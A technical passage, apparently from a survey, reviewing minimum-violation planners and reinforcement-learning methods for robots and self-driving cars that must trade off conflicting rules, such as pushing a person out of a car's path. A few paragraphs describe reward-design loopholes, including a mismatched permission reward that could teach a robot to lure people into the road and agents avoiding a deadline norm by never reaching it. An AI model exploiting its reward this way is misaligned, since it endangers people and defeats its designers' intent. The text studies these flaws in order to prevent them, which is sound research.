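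1. A program translates each formula into an automaton, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method. Some states count as *accepting*, and a path satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state again and again for ever. For "always, no push", the state "no push so far" is accepting and the dead end after the first push is not.
2. The program joins the automata into one that works in rounds. In each round, the planner may include or skip each formula. Including a formula earns its reward, but the round cannot continue until that formula's automaton is in an accepting state.
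3. The program pairs every state of the map with every state of the joint automaton. In the resulting *product*, each state records where the robot is and which rules it has already broken.
4. The planner searches the product for a path to the start of a round, followed by a loop that completes the round with the highest reward. The robot follows the path once and repeats the loop for ever.

| Path | No hit | No push | Door | Total |
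|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, hit, then stay at the door | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Start, push, then stay at the door | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Start, push, then alternate between door and push | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The planner cannot get the reward for "no push" after a push, because the automaton for that rule is stuck in its dead end and the round would never finish. The best total is therefore 5, and the robot rescues the person.

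However, the last path in the table also earns 5. "Always, no push" is already false after the rescue, so pushing the person again does not lower the total, and the search may return either path. A tackle would also earn as much as a push. This planner finds the best path for rules that are either kept or broken, but it does not favor paths that limit a violation once it has started.

Tůmová and colleagues need only one search, whereas running a separate search for every subset of the rules would take up to 8 searches for three rules and 1,024 for ten. Their search takes time proportional to at most $P \log P$, where $P$ is the size of the product, and always finds a path with the highest possible reward on the map. However, $P$ can grow exponentially with the combined length of the formulas. The example has 4 map states, 8 combinations of states for three two-state automata and 4 positions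 within a round, which makes up to 128 product states.

In an example from Tůmová and colleagues, an enemy holds three friendly units captive, and three unmanned aircraft must pass seven enemy targets to reach them. Rescuing a unit and following a rule about the order of the pick-ups each earn 10 points, and bringing an aircraft home intact earns 1. No plan can achieve everything, so the planner sacrifices one aircraft and rescues two of the units, for a total of 32 points.

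### Sampling in continuous space

A map detailed enough to describe a car's motion would be enormous, so Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, build the map from random samples during the search. They also measure violations by time. A rule's *level of unsafety* is the shortest total time that must be cut from the trajectory for the rest to comply, multiplied by the rule's weight. With a weight of 1, a 0.2-second push has a level of 0.2, and a second push of the same length adds another 0.2. Any further pushing after the rescue therefore makes the trajectory score worse, although a tackle still counts the same as a push of equal length.

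The rules belong to ranked classes, with weights inside each class. The planner repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random state, such as a position and heading for a car.
2. It finds the earlier samples nearby, within a radius that shrinks as the samples accumulate.
3. From each of these neighbours, it computes the fastest feasible motion to the new state, and discards any motion that hits an obstacle.
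4. It uses automata to work out which rules each remaining motion breaks and for how long.
5. It links the new state to the neighbour that gives the least violation from the start, and uses travel time to break ties.
6. It checks whether any neighbour now has a better route through the new state, and changes the links if so.

In the simulations, a car drove at constant speed past stationary obstacles. The most important rule was to keep off the pavement, and the next was not to cross a solid centre line. In the lowest-priority class, driving on the wrong side incurred a penalty of 1 per unit of time, and each crossing of a dotted line incurred a penalty of 10.

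Without any rules, the car took a short cut over the pavement. With rules only about the pavement and the direction of travel, it moved into the wrong lane to pass each of two obstacles and returned to its own lane between them. With the penalty for crossing the dotted line added, it stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both. That path had a level of 84.1, against 87.4 for returning between the obstacles, so slightly more space between them could have reversed the choice.

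In another test, the planner's best path after a minute had a level of 28.3. After two minutes it had found a much longer detour with a level of 1.6, which counted as better because travel time ranks below every rule. In a third test, an early path crossed a solid line twice, and with more computing time the planner found one that crossed it once.

Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the path converges to the best one with probability 1 as the number of samples goes to infinity. The proof doesn't limit how bad the path may be after any given time. A robot with 1.2 seconds to plan has to act on an early path, which may break more rules than necessary. We therefore can't conclude that a robot broke the rules as little as possible just because it used a minimum-violation planner.

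Another problem is that the planner considers only trajectories that reach the destination and minimises violations among those, so the destination outranks every rule. If a person blocked every route to the door, a delivery robot with this planner would push them aside, because it cannot choose to stay put. It would be safer to treat reaching the destination as a low-priority rule.

The group also ran the planner on a driverless golf cart on the National University of Singapore campus, at about 10 kilometres per hour. To plan quickly enough, the software dropped samples the cart could no longer reach, and stopped sampling when the level of unsafety had almost stopped changing. When a stalled car blocked its lane, the cart moved into the oncoming lane, overtook the car and returned to its own lane, although the best route without the rules would have cut through the oncoming lane.

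### Relaxing rules in order of priority

Instead of collecting samples, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, compute the controls directly. They give each rule a margin $b(x)$, which is positive or zero as long as the vehicle complies. In the simplest case, the controls have to satisfy

$$\dot b(x) + \alpha(b(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Suppose the margin is a distance in metres and $\alpha(b) = b$. With 2 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by at most 2 metres per second, and with half a metre to spare, by at most half a metre per second. It can never fall below zero. Engineers call $b$ a control barrier function. At each time step, finding the controls is a small optimisation problem, which usually takes less than a hundredth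 of a second.

The rules belong to ranked groups. The planner first tries to enforce them all. If that fails, it relaxes the lowest group and tries again. With three groups, where group 1 is the lowest, it relaxes them in this order: none; 1; 2; 1 and 2; 3; 1 and 3; 2 and 3; all. This order follows binary counting, and in the worst case $N$ groups require $2^N$ attempts. The planner still penalises violations of relaxed rules.

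Xiao and colleagues tested this on three simulated streets with eight rules, the lowest-ranked of which set a minimum speed. On the first street, the car had to slow down to keep the required distance from a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle and a pedestrian. The planner relaxed the minimum speed, with a violation score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the car kept every other rule. The second street gave a similar result.

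On the third street, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle. The planner again relaxed only the minimum speed, so the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was the best trajectory by the paper's definition, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable. When they relaxed the lane-keeping and comfort rules by hand, the car drove round the vehicle. The search had worked correctly, but the only rule against getting blocked was the minimum speed, which had the lowest priority.

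The same procedure can judge a trajectory that somebody else proposes. It fails the trajectory if the planner can find a better one. In one test, a hand-drawn path strayed slightly from its lane and came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, a violation of 0.01. The planner found a path that kept its distance from the vehicle but violated the minimum speed by 0.742, so the hand-drawn path failed. Xiao and colleagues worry that this procedure would fail too many trajectories, and suggest a "provisional pass" for those only slightly worse than the planner's alternative.

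If all the small optimisation problems have solutions, the rules that remain in force hold throughout the trajectory. If one has no solution, the planner relaxes more rules. The extra violation may be unnecessary, because the planner works one step at a time and an earlier step may have caused the failure.

### A reward that preserves rank

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid the $2^N$ attempts by turning the ranking into a single reward. The rank of a trajectory depends on which rules it satisfies. The top rank goes to trajectories that satisfy them all, the next to those that break only the least important rule, and so on. The reward is

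$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\, \mathrm{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{\rho_i}{N} \right)$$

where $\mathrm{step}(\rho_i)$ is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule $i$ and 0 if not, $a$ is slightly more than 2, and the robustness values $\rho_i$ lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. The first term rewards the satisfied rules and the second adds the average robustness.

A trajectory with a better rank always has a higher reward. If rule $k$ is the most important rule that only one of two trajectories satisfies, satisfying it adds $a^{N-k+1}$ to that trajectory's reward. All the lower rules together add less than $a^{N-k+1} - a$ to the other trajectory's reward, and the two averages differ by at most $a$, so the other trajectory's reward is still lower.

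For the robot, we rank rule 2 (no impact) above rule 1 (no force over 20 newtons) and set $a = 2.01$. To bring the robustness values into range, we divide force by 200 newtons and speed by 8 metres per second, then apply the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Option | Satisfies | Reward for satisfied rules | Average robustness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | rule 2 | 4.04 | −0.29 | 3.75 |
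| Tackle | rule 2 | 4.04 | −0.48 | 3.56 |
| Wait | rule 1 | 2.01 | −0.33 | 1.68 |
| Nudge | neither | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

The push ranks above the tackle because it has the higher average robustness. The nudge ranks last, although it would cut the speed at which the car hits the person from 8 metres per second to 4. If there were no time for a full push, the robot would wait instead of nudging, because waiting breaks one rule and nudging breaks two. With a lexicographic order that compares impact speeds first, the robot would choose the nudge.

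The reward has many local maxima, so the planner works in two stages. It first simulates a tree of 7,776 rough manoeuvres, with six combinations of steering and acceleration at each of five points, and picks the one with the highest reward. It then improves this manoeuvre in ten small steps, with a smooth curve replacing the step function. The theorem guarantees that the exact reward ranks trajectories correctly, but the planner may still miss the best one.

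Veer and colleagues simulated a car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle. If the car was going too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line into the next lane. If another vehicle occupied that lane, the car crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. If it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. The settings stayed the same throughout, and planning took about 0.09 seconds each time, or at most 0.13 seconds at junctions.

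### Packing violations into one integer

Halder and colleagues also use a single score, but theirs keeps some information about how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. They sort each rule's violations into fixed intervals, or levels, with level 0 for full compliance. They then write the levels in binary and join them into one number, with the most important rule on the left. A rule with $m$ levels besides level 0 needs $\lceil \log_2(m+1) \rceil$ bits.

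In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. These rules have 1, 6 and 3 levels of violation, so they need 1, 3 and 2 bits. A collision adds 32 to the score, each level of lost progress adds 4 and each level of lane violation adds 1.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Bits | Score |
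|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| e: keeps to the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The lower rules can never add up to a full unit of a higher one, so the trajectory with the lowest score is always the best in the lexicographic order of levels. Trajectory c makes slightly more progress than a, but both are at level 1 for progress, so their order depends on the lane rule, and a ranks higher.

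To find the lowest score, the planner simulates many random variations of its current plan, moves the plan towards those with low scores, and repeats this 20 times with smaller and smaller variations. It keeps the lowest-scoring trajectory it has found. With unlimited samples it would converge to the lowest possible score, but with a limited number it may not.

#### What the experiments found

Halder and colleagues first tested the levels on a simple system with eight rules, for which they could compute the exact optimum. In one case, with five levels per rule spread over a range from 0 to 10, sorting added an average of 0.9 to each rule's violation. Across 10,000 random cases, the added violation shrank as the number of levels grew. On the same cases, the original version of their search found the optimum 63% of the time, and its score averaged 4.13% above the optimum. Their improvements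 reduced this gap to 0.26% with fewer samples.

They then ran the planner on 1,750 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection with 12 rules. The method that takes one rule at a time failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, it did about as well as the method that uses a single score, but took 4.9 seconds on average instead of 0.38. The planner also matched or beat each of five other search methods in 74% to 93% of the scenarios.

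These times are still too long for live driving. At a simulated junction, the car follows each plan for only 0.2 seconds before it needs a new one, so the planner would have to be about twice as fast. Halder and colleagues intend to test the planner on a real vehicle.

Ten of the 12 rules have 31 levels of violation each, but the rule against collisions has only one. If a crash is unavoidable, all crashes therefore score the same on that rule, and lower-priority rules such as lane keeping decide between a gentle crash and a violent one. Halder and colleagues note that one could divide the violations differently. The whole score uses 52 bits, so a 64-bit integer would have room for several thousand levels of collision severity.

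### Approval of deliberate violations

Halder and colleagues treat the minimum-violation planner as a last resort. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule, and a second program may try to repair a plan that breaks one. The vehicle looks for the trajectory that violates the rules least only if both fail. Halder and colleagues propose that a human safety operator or an automatic verification system should approve this trajectory first, because the vehicle would be breaking a rule on purpose. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

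Requiring approval to break a rule would work well for the badly parked car in Singapore, because an autonomous vehicle can wait behind it while an operator decides whether it may cross the double white line. But no operator can assess the robot's push in 1.2 seconds, so that check would have to be automatic. The fail-safe manoeuvre is also a problem for the robot, because a vehicle can usually stop without harming anyone, but if the robot does nothing, the car hits the person. Refusing to approve the push is therefore also a decision to let a rule be broken.

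An automatic check could use Xiao and colleagues' test and reject a violation if it finds a better trajectory in time. This would catch a tackle when a push is enough, but not a mistake in the rules or their order, because the test and the planner share them. D'Amato and colleagues' conditions for setting aside the traffic code would be a more independent check, since they depend on whether a collision is imminent and whether the manoeuvre endangers anyone else.

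### When other people are unpredictable

All these planners need information about what other people will do. Tůmová and colleagues assume that the result of each move on the map is certain, and Veer and colleagues assume that the future movements of other vehicles are known. Halder and colleagues predict that everyone will keep their current velocity. In their simulated junction, the car let an ambulance pass and then planned to cross because a driver at the side was not moving. That driver suddenly cut in front, and the car had to brake hard. It avoided a collision because it replanned every 0.2 seconds.

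Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. A proof that a trajectory violates the rules least is therefore only as reliable as the prediction it uses. If the driver was going to swerve anyway, the least-violating trajectory under the robot's prediction includes an unnecessary push.

Tůmová and colleagues describe two earlier approaches that allow for uncertainty. In one, Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner rank the rules and look for a strategy that satisfies as many as possible from the top down, whatever the surroundings do. If rule 2 ranks first, the robot pushes even if a collision is very unlikely, as it does under Engesser and Ciabattoni's worst-case assumption. Damm and Finkbeiner's approach also ignores every rule below the first one it cannot guarantee, so it has no preference between a push and a tackle.

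Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis instead multiply each rule's reward by the probability of satisfying it. Suppose rule 1 has a reward of 1 and rule 2 a reward of 10, and the car will hit the person with probability $p$ if the robot waits. Waiting earns $10(1-p) + 1$ on average and pushing earns 10, so the robot pushes if $p$ is above 10%. This policy is more sensible, but the threshold is the same for a car at 8 metres per second and one at walking pace, because the reward depends only on whether the car hits the person.

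A packed score keeps the rules in strict priority order only when each trajectory has a definite outcome. In Halder and colleagues' overtaking example, a collision adds 32 to the score and one level of lost progress adds 4. If a planner averaged the score over several predicted futures, a 10% risk of collision would add only 3.2, so the planner would accept that risk to gain one level of progress. To preserve the order under uncertainty, it would have to average each rule's violation separately and compare the averages in order of priority. As with any strict priority, tiny differences in collision risk would then decide the choice.

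### Conflicts caused by a short horizon

A planner computes only the next few seconds of a trajectory, so it may detect a conflict too late to avoid it. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* that a vehicle with a 2-second planning horizon usually cannot prevent a violation that would occur in 2.1 seconds.

One example is a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign, which it must pass in the right-hand lane. While the sign is beyond the planning horizon, overtaking breaks no rule, so the planner continues. When the sign comes within the horizon, the truck is still alongside and the car cannot get back into the right-hand lane. A minimum-violation planner would correctly find that passing the sign in the wrong lane is the least bad option, although the car could have dropped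 back behind the truck earlier.

The same can happen with the push. Suppose the car approaches at a steady 8 metres per second, and the person needs 4 seconds to hear a shout, look round and step back. The robot has to shout while the car is at least 32 metres away. If its planner looks 3 seconds ahead, as Halder and colleagues' planner does, it won't predict the collision until the car is 24 metres away. By then it is too late to shout, and the push is the least violation available, so the robot pushes. But someone who looked at the whole episode would conclude that the push was avoidable, and under the legal defence of necessity it matters whether there was a reasonable alternative.

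A longer horizon helps, but Halder and colleagues report that computing time grows in proportion to it, and predictions of what people will do get worse further ahead. Huang and colleagues keep the short horizon and add an estimate of later violations to the planner's cost. They use reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make this estimate, based on the robustness of three German motorway rules. It also takes into account no-overtaking signs up to 100 metres away, whereas a 2-second plan at 30 metres per second covers only 60 metres. In tests on recorded German motorway traffic, the system predicted and prevented violations beyond the planning horizon.

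After an incident, an investigator can look for avoidable conflicts by running Xiao and colleagues' test from an earlier starting point. A test that starts when the push begins may find no better trajectory. If it starts 5 seconds before the impact, when the car is 40 metres away, it can find the trajectory in which the robot shouts, provided the planner includes shouting among the robot's actions. The test should use only information the robot could have had at the time, because a planner given the outcome would also find alternatives that nobody could have foreseen.

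## Training policies to violate norms as little as possible

The planners described so far need a model that predicts what each action will lead to. An agent without such a model can learn by trial and error. It acts in a Markov decision process like the one in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, but with a reward for each step. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It tries out actions and looks for a policy, a function from states to actions, that maximises the expected value of

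$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of this total for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state $s'$. The trained policy picks the action with the highest $Q$.

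If a delivery robot earns reward only for speed, it will learn to shove people aside whenever that saves time. To prevent this, we can block the forbidden actions or penalise the robot for them during training.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a shield to block unsafe actions. They compute the shield before training, from a temporal-logic formula and a simplified model of the surroundings. The computation treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the surroundings, and finds the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can satisfy the formula forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent inside this region, so a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each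 choice or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

When a car is about to hit the person in the road, the formula "rule 1 and rule 2" is false whatever the robot does. If the opponent can cause this situation at any time, the winning region is empty and no shield for the formula exists. A shield for rule 1 alone exists, but it stops the robot from pushing the person.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer kind of shield that limits the probability of violating the formula and tracks how much of this "violation budget" remains. But if every action is certain to violate the formula, the budget in that state has to be 1. The shield then permits every action, including the tackle, so it doesn't help the robot choose either.

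### A theorem prover that checks each action

The normative supervisor, which coped with the merchant's conflicting obligations earlier, does give guidance when every action breaks a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attach it to an agent that has already finished training. At each step:

1. The supervisor translates the state into facts, and adds rules about what each action counts as.
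2. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic works out which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them.
3. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest $Q$.
4. If no action remains, the supervisor gives each one a score. It supposes that the action is obligatory, counts the rules that then apply, and subtracts the rules that the supposition defeats. The policy chooses among the actions with the highest score.

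They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, whose title character collects food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each, but the main norm forbids this. If an edible ghost is just to the north, moving north counts as eating it, so the supervisor removes that move.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tested a policy that had learned to eat ghosts, running 1,000 games with each of several sets of norms, in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*.

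| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue, orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00, 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0.00, 0.00 |

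When the norm banned eating any ghost, the supervisor prevented about 98% of violations and hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. The prover took about a millisecond per decision. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man is forced to break this norm only when ghosts block both ways out of a passage or the only way out of a dead end. The supervisor saves a report of each forced violation, with the position and the available actions, so that someone can later check whether it was necessary.

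It also handled a contrary-to-duty obligation, which says that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must stand still while doing so. When Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts, the supervisor then recommended only standing still.

The last two rows of the table show a weakness. Pac-Man can win without touching a power pellet, but it rarely did, partly because the policy had learned without the supervisor. It kept recommending routes that the supervisor blocked, and its second choice was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man waited until a ghost caught it. (In the last row, the forbidden areas also contained food that Pac-Man needed to win.)

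Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows what can go wrong because the supervisor checks only one step ahead. A self-driving car follows a one-way street to a private road. By the time the supervisor detects the problem, the car has to either trespass or reverse illegally. The robot that should have shouted earlier has the same problem.

The scores do not measure how badly an action breaks a norm. If waiting, pushing and tackling each defeat one rule, they get the same score, and the policy chooses among them by the reward it learned to pursue, such as a reward for fast delivery.

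An earlier method of Neufeld's penalizes the agent during training for each action that breaks a norm. Reducing these penalties takes priority over the agent's task, so it learns to avoid violations in advance. But the penalty is the same however many norms an action breaks. In the merchant game, a merchant under attack in a dangerous area is already breaking the norm against being there. Fighting the bandits therefore brings the same penalty as handing over the goods, which a second norm requires, and the trained merchant fights. To fix this, Neufeld counts the norms each action breaks and uses the count to choose between equally penalized actions.

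### A penalty for each norm

Another remedy is to give every norm its own penalty. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, do this in a 2024 paper. They adapt the "restraining bolt" of Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues, named after a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. The original gives an agent extra reward for satisfying temporal-logic formulas. A *normative* restraining bolt instead penalises it for satisfying formulas that describe violations:

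| Norm | Formula for its violation |
|---|---|
| Do not push | $F\,\mathit{push}$ |
| When $q$, do $p$ | $F(q \wedge \neg p)$ |
| After a wrongful push, help before a minute is up | $F(\mathit{wrongful\ push} \wedge (\neg \mathit{help}\; U\; \mathit{minute\ up}))$ |

The formulas describe trajectories and do not express obligation itself, so they avoid the difficulties raised in the dispute over LTL and norms. An automaton again tracks each formula, and the agent receives the penalty when the automaton reaches its final state.

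Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation, so a second push brings a second penalty. This avoids the flaw in Tůmová and colleagues' planner, where nothing discouraged further pushes after the rescue. For a norm that requires something to continue until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state, and the penalties continue as long as the violation does.

The learning algorithm treats the states of the automata as part of the state of the world. It can then use ordinary Q-learning, even though a penalty may depend on what happened many steps earlier.

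#### Permissions

A permission is a second formula with a reward that cancels the penalty. For the robot, we could write:

- $F\,\mathit{push}$, with a penalty of 100
- $F(\mathit{push} \wedge \mathit{car})$, with a reward of 100

Pushing someone out of the way of a car satisfies both formulas, so the penalty and reward cancel and the total includes no violation, as with an exception clause. The penalty and reward have to stay equal. If someone lowered the penalty to 80 but left the reward at 100, the robot would gain 20 points from every such push and could learn to lure people into the road.

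To represent outweighing, we leave out the permission and give the collision its own penalty. With penalties of 130 for a push and 160 for a collision, the robot should learn to push when the chance of a collision is above about 81%, as with the weighted sum. The robot learns from experience how often cars in a given situation hit people, so we don't have to supply the probability.

#### Why not reward compliance?

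Neufeld and colleagues use a small version of the merchant game to show that rewarding an agent for complying is not equivalent to penalizing it for violations. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers to the market. Cutting wood is forbidden. The compliance formula, "always, if at a tree, do not cut", is true at every step until the merchant cuts wood, even if there is no tree nearby. The merchant can therefore collect the compliance reward $r$ by making the game last longer.

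Starting in a dangerous area, it has three main options. It can deliver only ore, as the norm requires, or deliver both ore and wood. Or it can stay where it is for 15 steps, failing to escape from bandits, until the game ends with a loss of 50 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

- Delivering only ore beats delivering both if $r$ is above $50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.14$.
- Delivering only ore beats staying put if $r$ is below 59.99, because staying put collects $r$ for five more steps.

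No reward satisfies both conditions. If a penalty for cutting wood replaces the reward, staying put earns nothing and still ends with the loss of 50 points. Any penalty above 103.14 makes delivering only ore the best option. Similarly, a robot that earned points for every second without pushing anyone would have a reason to deliver slowly.

In the full game, the bolt also solved the problem that neither LTL formula had solved in the study by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni. Through trial and error, they had settled on penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods when attacked. With these penalties, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second.

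### Computing the penalties

The 2025 version, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, replaces this trial and error with a calculation. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns one $Q$ for its task and one for each norm, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum of their values. The weights of the norms are the penalties.

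They call a policy *maximally compliant* if, from every state, it does as well on each norm as any policy could. Their first theorem is that such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm at once. Their second is that such a policy exists if, in every state, a single action is optimal for all the norms. In effect, the condition is that there are no dilemmas. The robot beside the road fails it, because the robot can keep rule 1 only by waiting, which breaks rule 2.

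For dilemmas, a person ranks the norms, and the agent needs a policy that minimises violations in lexicographic order. Two further theorems state that such a policy always exists, and that an agent that learns the best policy for the computed penalties follows the ranking. The computation has three steps:

1. An algorithm finds all the policies that are best for some choice of penalties.
2. It picks the one that the ranking requires.
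3. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others.

Debreu's result about continuous quantities does not rule this out, because the agent chooses from a finite number of policies.

In one case study, the merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. It has to cross one dangerous area to get to the market. With only the norm against entering dangerous areas, it circles near its home until time runs out. With both norms, it crosses that area but avoids another, even though the route through the other has more resources.

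The computed penalty is 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the sunset norm ranks higher. The merchant presumably needs little extra incentive to reach the market, where it gets paid, but a lot to give up the richer route. The penalties are just large enough to produce the right behaviour with these particular rewards, so they don't measure how important the norms are. If the rewards change, the penalties have to be recomputed, because a larger reward might outweigh the old penalty.

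For the norms about danger and handing over goods, the method found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, roughly half those chosen by hand. In the last case study, a ban on cutting wood has a penalty of 88.1, and a permission to cut wood when carrying none takes effect after 15 steps. The merchant leaves the first tree alone, cuts wood from the second once the permission applies, and then stops cutting. Because each norm has its own $Q$, the agent can suspend or restore a norm without retraining. This would suit the rugby player, who can give and withdraw consent during a session.

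The algorithm's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The number of policies it may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of states, and every automaton multiplies the number of states. For the merchant's two conflicting norms on a small map, finding the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Neural networks and conflicting norms

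Q-learning normally stores its estimates in a table, which becomes too large for complicated problems. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network. Its inputs are the current states of the automata and 83 features of a Pac-Man game, such as the positions of the ghosts. The paper uses two standard algorithms: a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates $Q$ for each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

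The maze is smaller than in the earlier experiments, with 55 food pellets and a maximum score of 1,795. Besides the ban on eating ghosts, there are three other norms:

- a permission to eat the blue ghost;
- an obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, which conflicts with the ban and ranks above it;
- an obligation to pause for a turn after eating a ghost.

Computing exact penalties was no longer feasible, so they searched for good ones. For each set of norms, a program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, training and testing five policies for each. They then trained 20 new policies with the best penalties and ran each for 10,000 games. The table gives the results for the algorithm used in each search, and PPO's results without norms for comparison.

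| Norms | Algorithm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games without an early ghost | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Ban | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Ban, blue permitted | DQN | 0.05 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat a ghost early | PPO | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Ban and eat early | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Ban and eat early, blue permitted | DQN | 0.21 | 17% | 89% | 1,223 |
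| Ban, eat early and pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

The row with the ban and the obligation to eat early is the closest to the robot's situation. Pac-Man has to break the ban once to meet the higher-priority obligation. It ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, and more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. So the policy broke the lower-priority norm when it had to and mostly obeyed it afterwards, as the robot should after the rescue. In the last row, Pac-Man almost always paused after eating a ghost.

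DQN did much worse on the ban and the obligation to eat early. It won only 18% of games and missed the deadline in 41%. It ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, so in about half the games it neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. In those games it must never have reached 100 points, which shows that an agent can avoid violating a norm with a deadline by never reaching the deadline.

When the ban was the only norm, the bolts led to fewer violations than two rival methods for neural networks, which averaged 0.06 and 0.19 per game. Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN on images of the game. The network learned the ban, the permission and, less reliably, the obligation to eat early, but training failed when the ban and the obligation conflicted. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity, and the network did not learn to connect the two.

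### Strict priority when some risk always remains

The 2025 method enforces a strict ranking of norms, which Neufeld and colleagues now consider a poor choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so strict priority keeps the car in the garage, even when its passengers need to travel or a lower norm requires it to drive.

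Suppose the robot's push fails to move the person in time in 2% of cases and its tackle fails in 1%. When either fails, the car hits the person at 8 metres per second.

| Option | Chance of a collision | Expected impact speed | Excess force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100% | 8 m/s | 0 N |
| Push | 2% | 0.16 m/s | 130 N |
| Tackle | 1% | 0.08 m/s | 380 N |

With rule 2 first, the robot tackles. This could be defended, since halving the risk of being hit by a car may be worth some bruises. But under strict priority the robot would still tackle if tackling failed in 1.999% of cases, and even if it always broke a bone. Rule 1 decided the choice when both options always worked, but it has no influence once their risks differ even slightly.

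Minimizing a weighted sum instead selects the push at the earlier weight of $w = 20$, because its total is 133.2 and the tackle's is 381.6. The tackle has the lower total only if $w$ is above 3,125.

#### A weaker ordering

Neufeld and colleagues keep the ranking but make it less strict. They score each trained policy by

$$\frac{\text{average game score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} \, c_i$$

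where $c_i$ is the policy's average compliance with norm $i$, from 0 for the most violations possible to 1 for none. The number $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and norms can share a rank. The base $b$ determines how strict the ranking is. As $b$ grows, the score approaches a strict priority order, and at $b = 1$ all the norms count equally.

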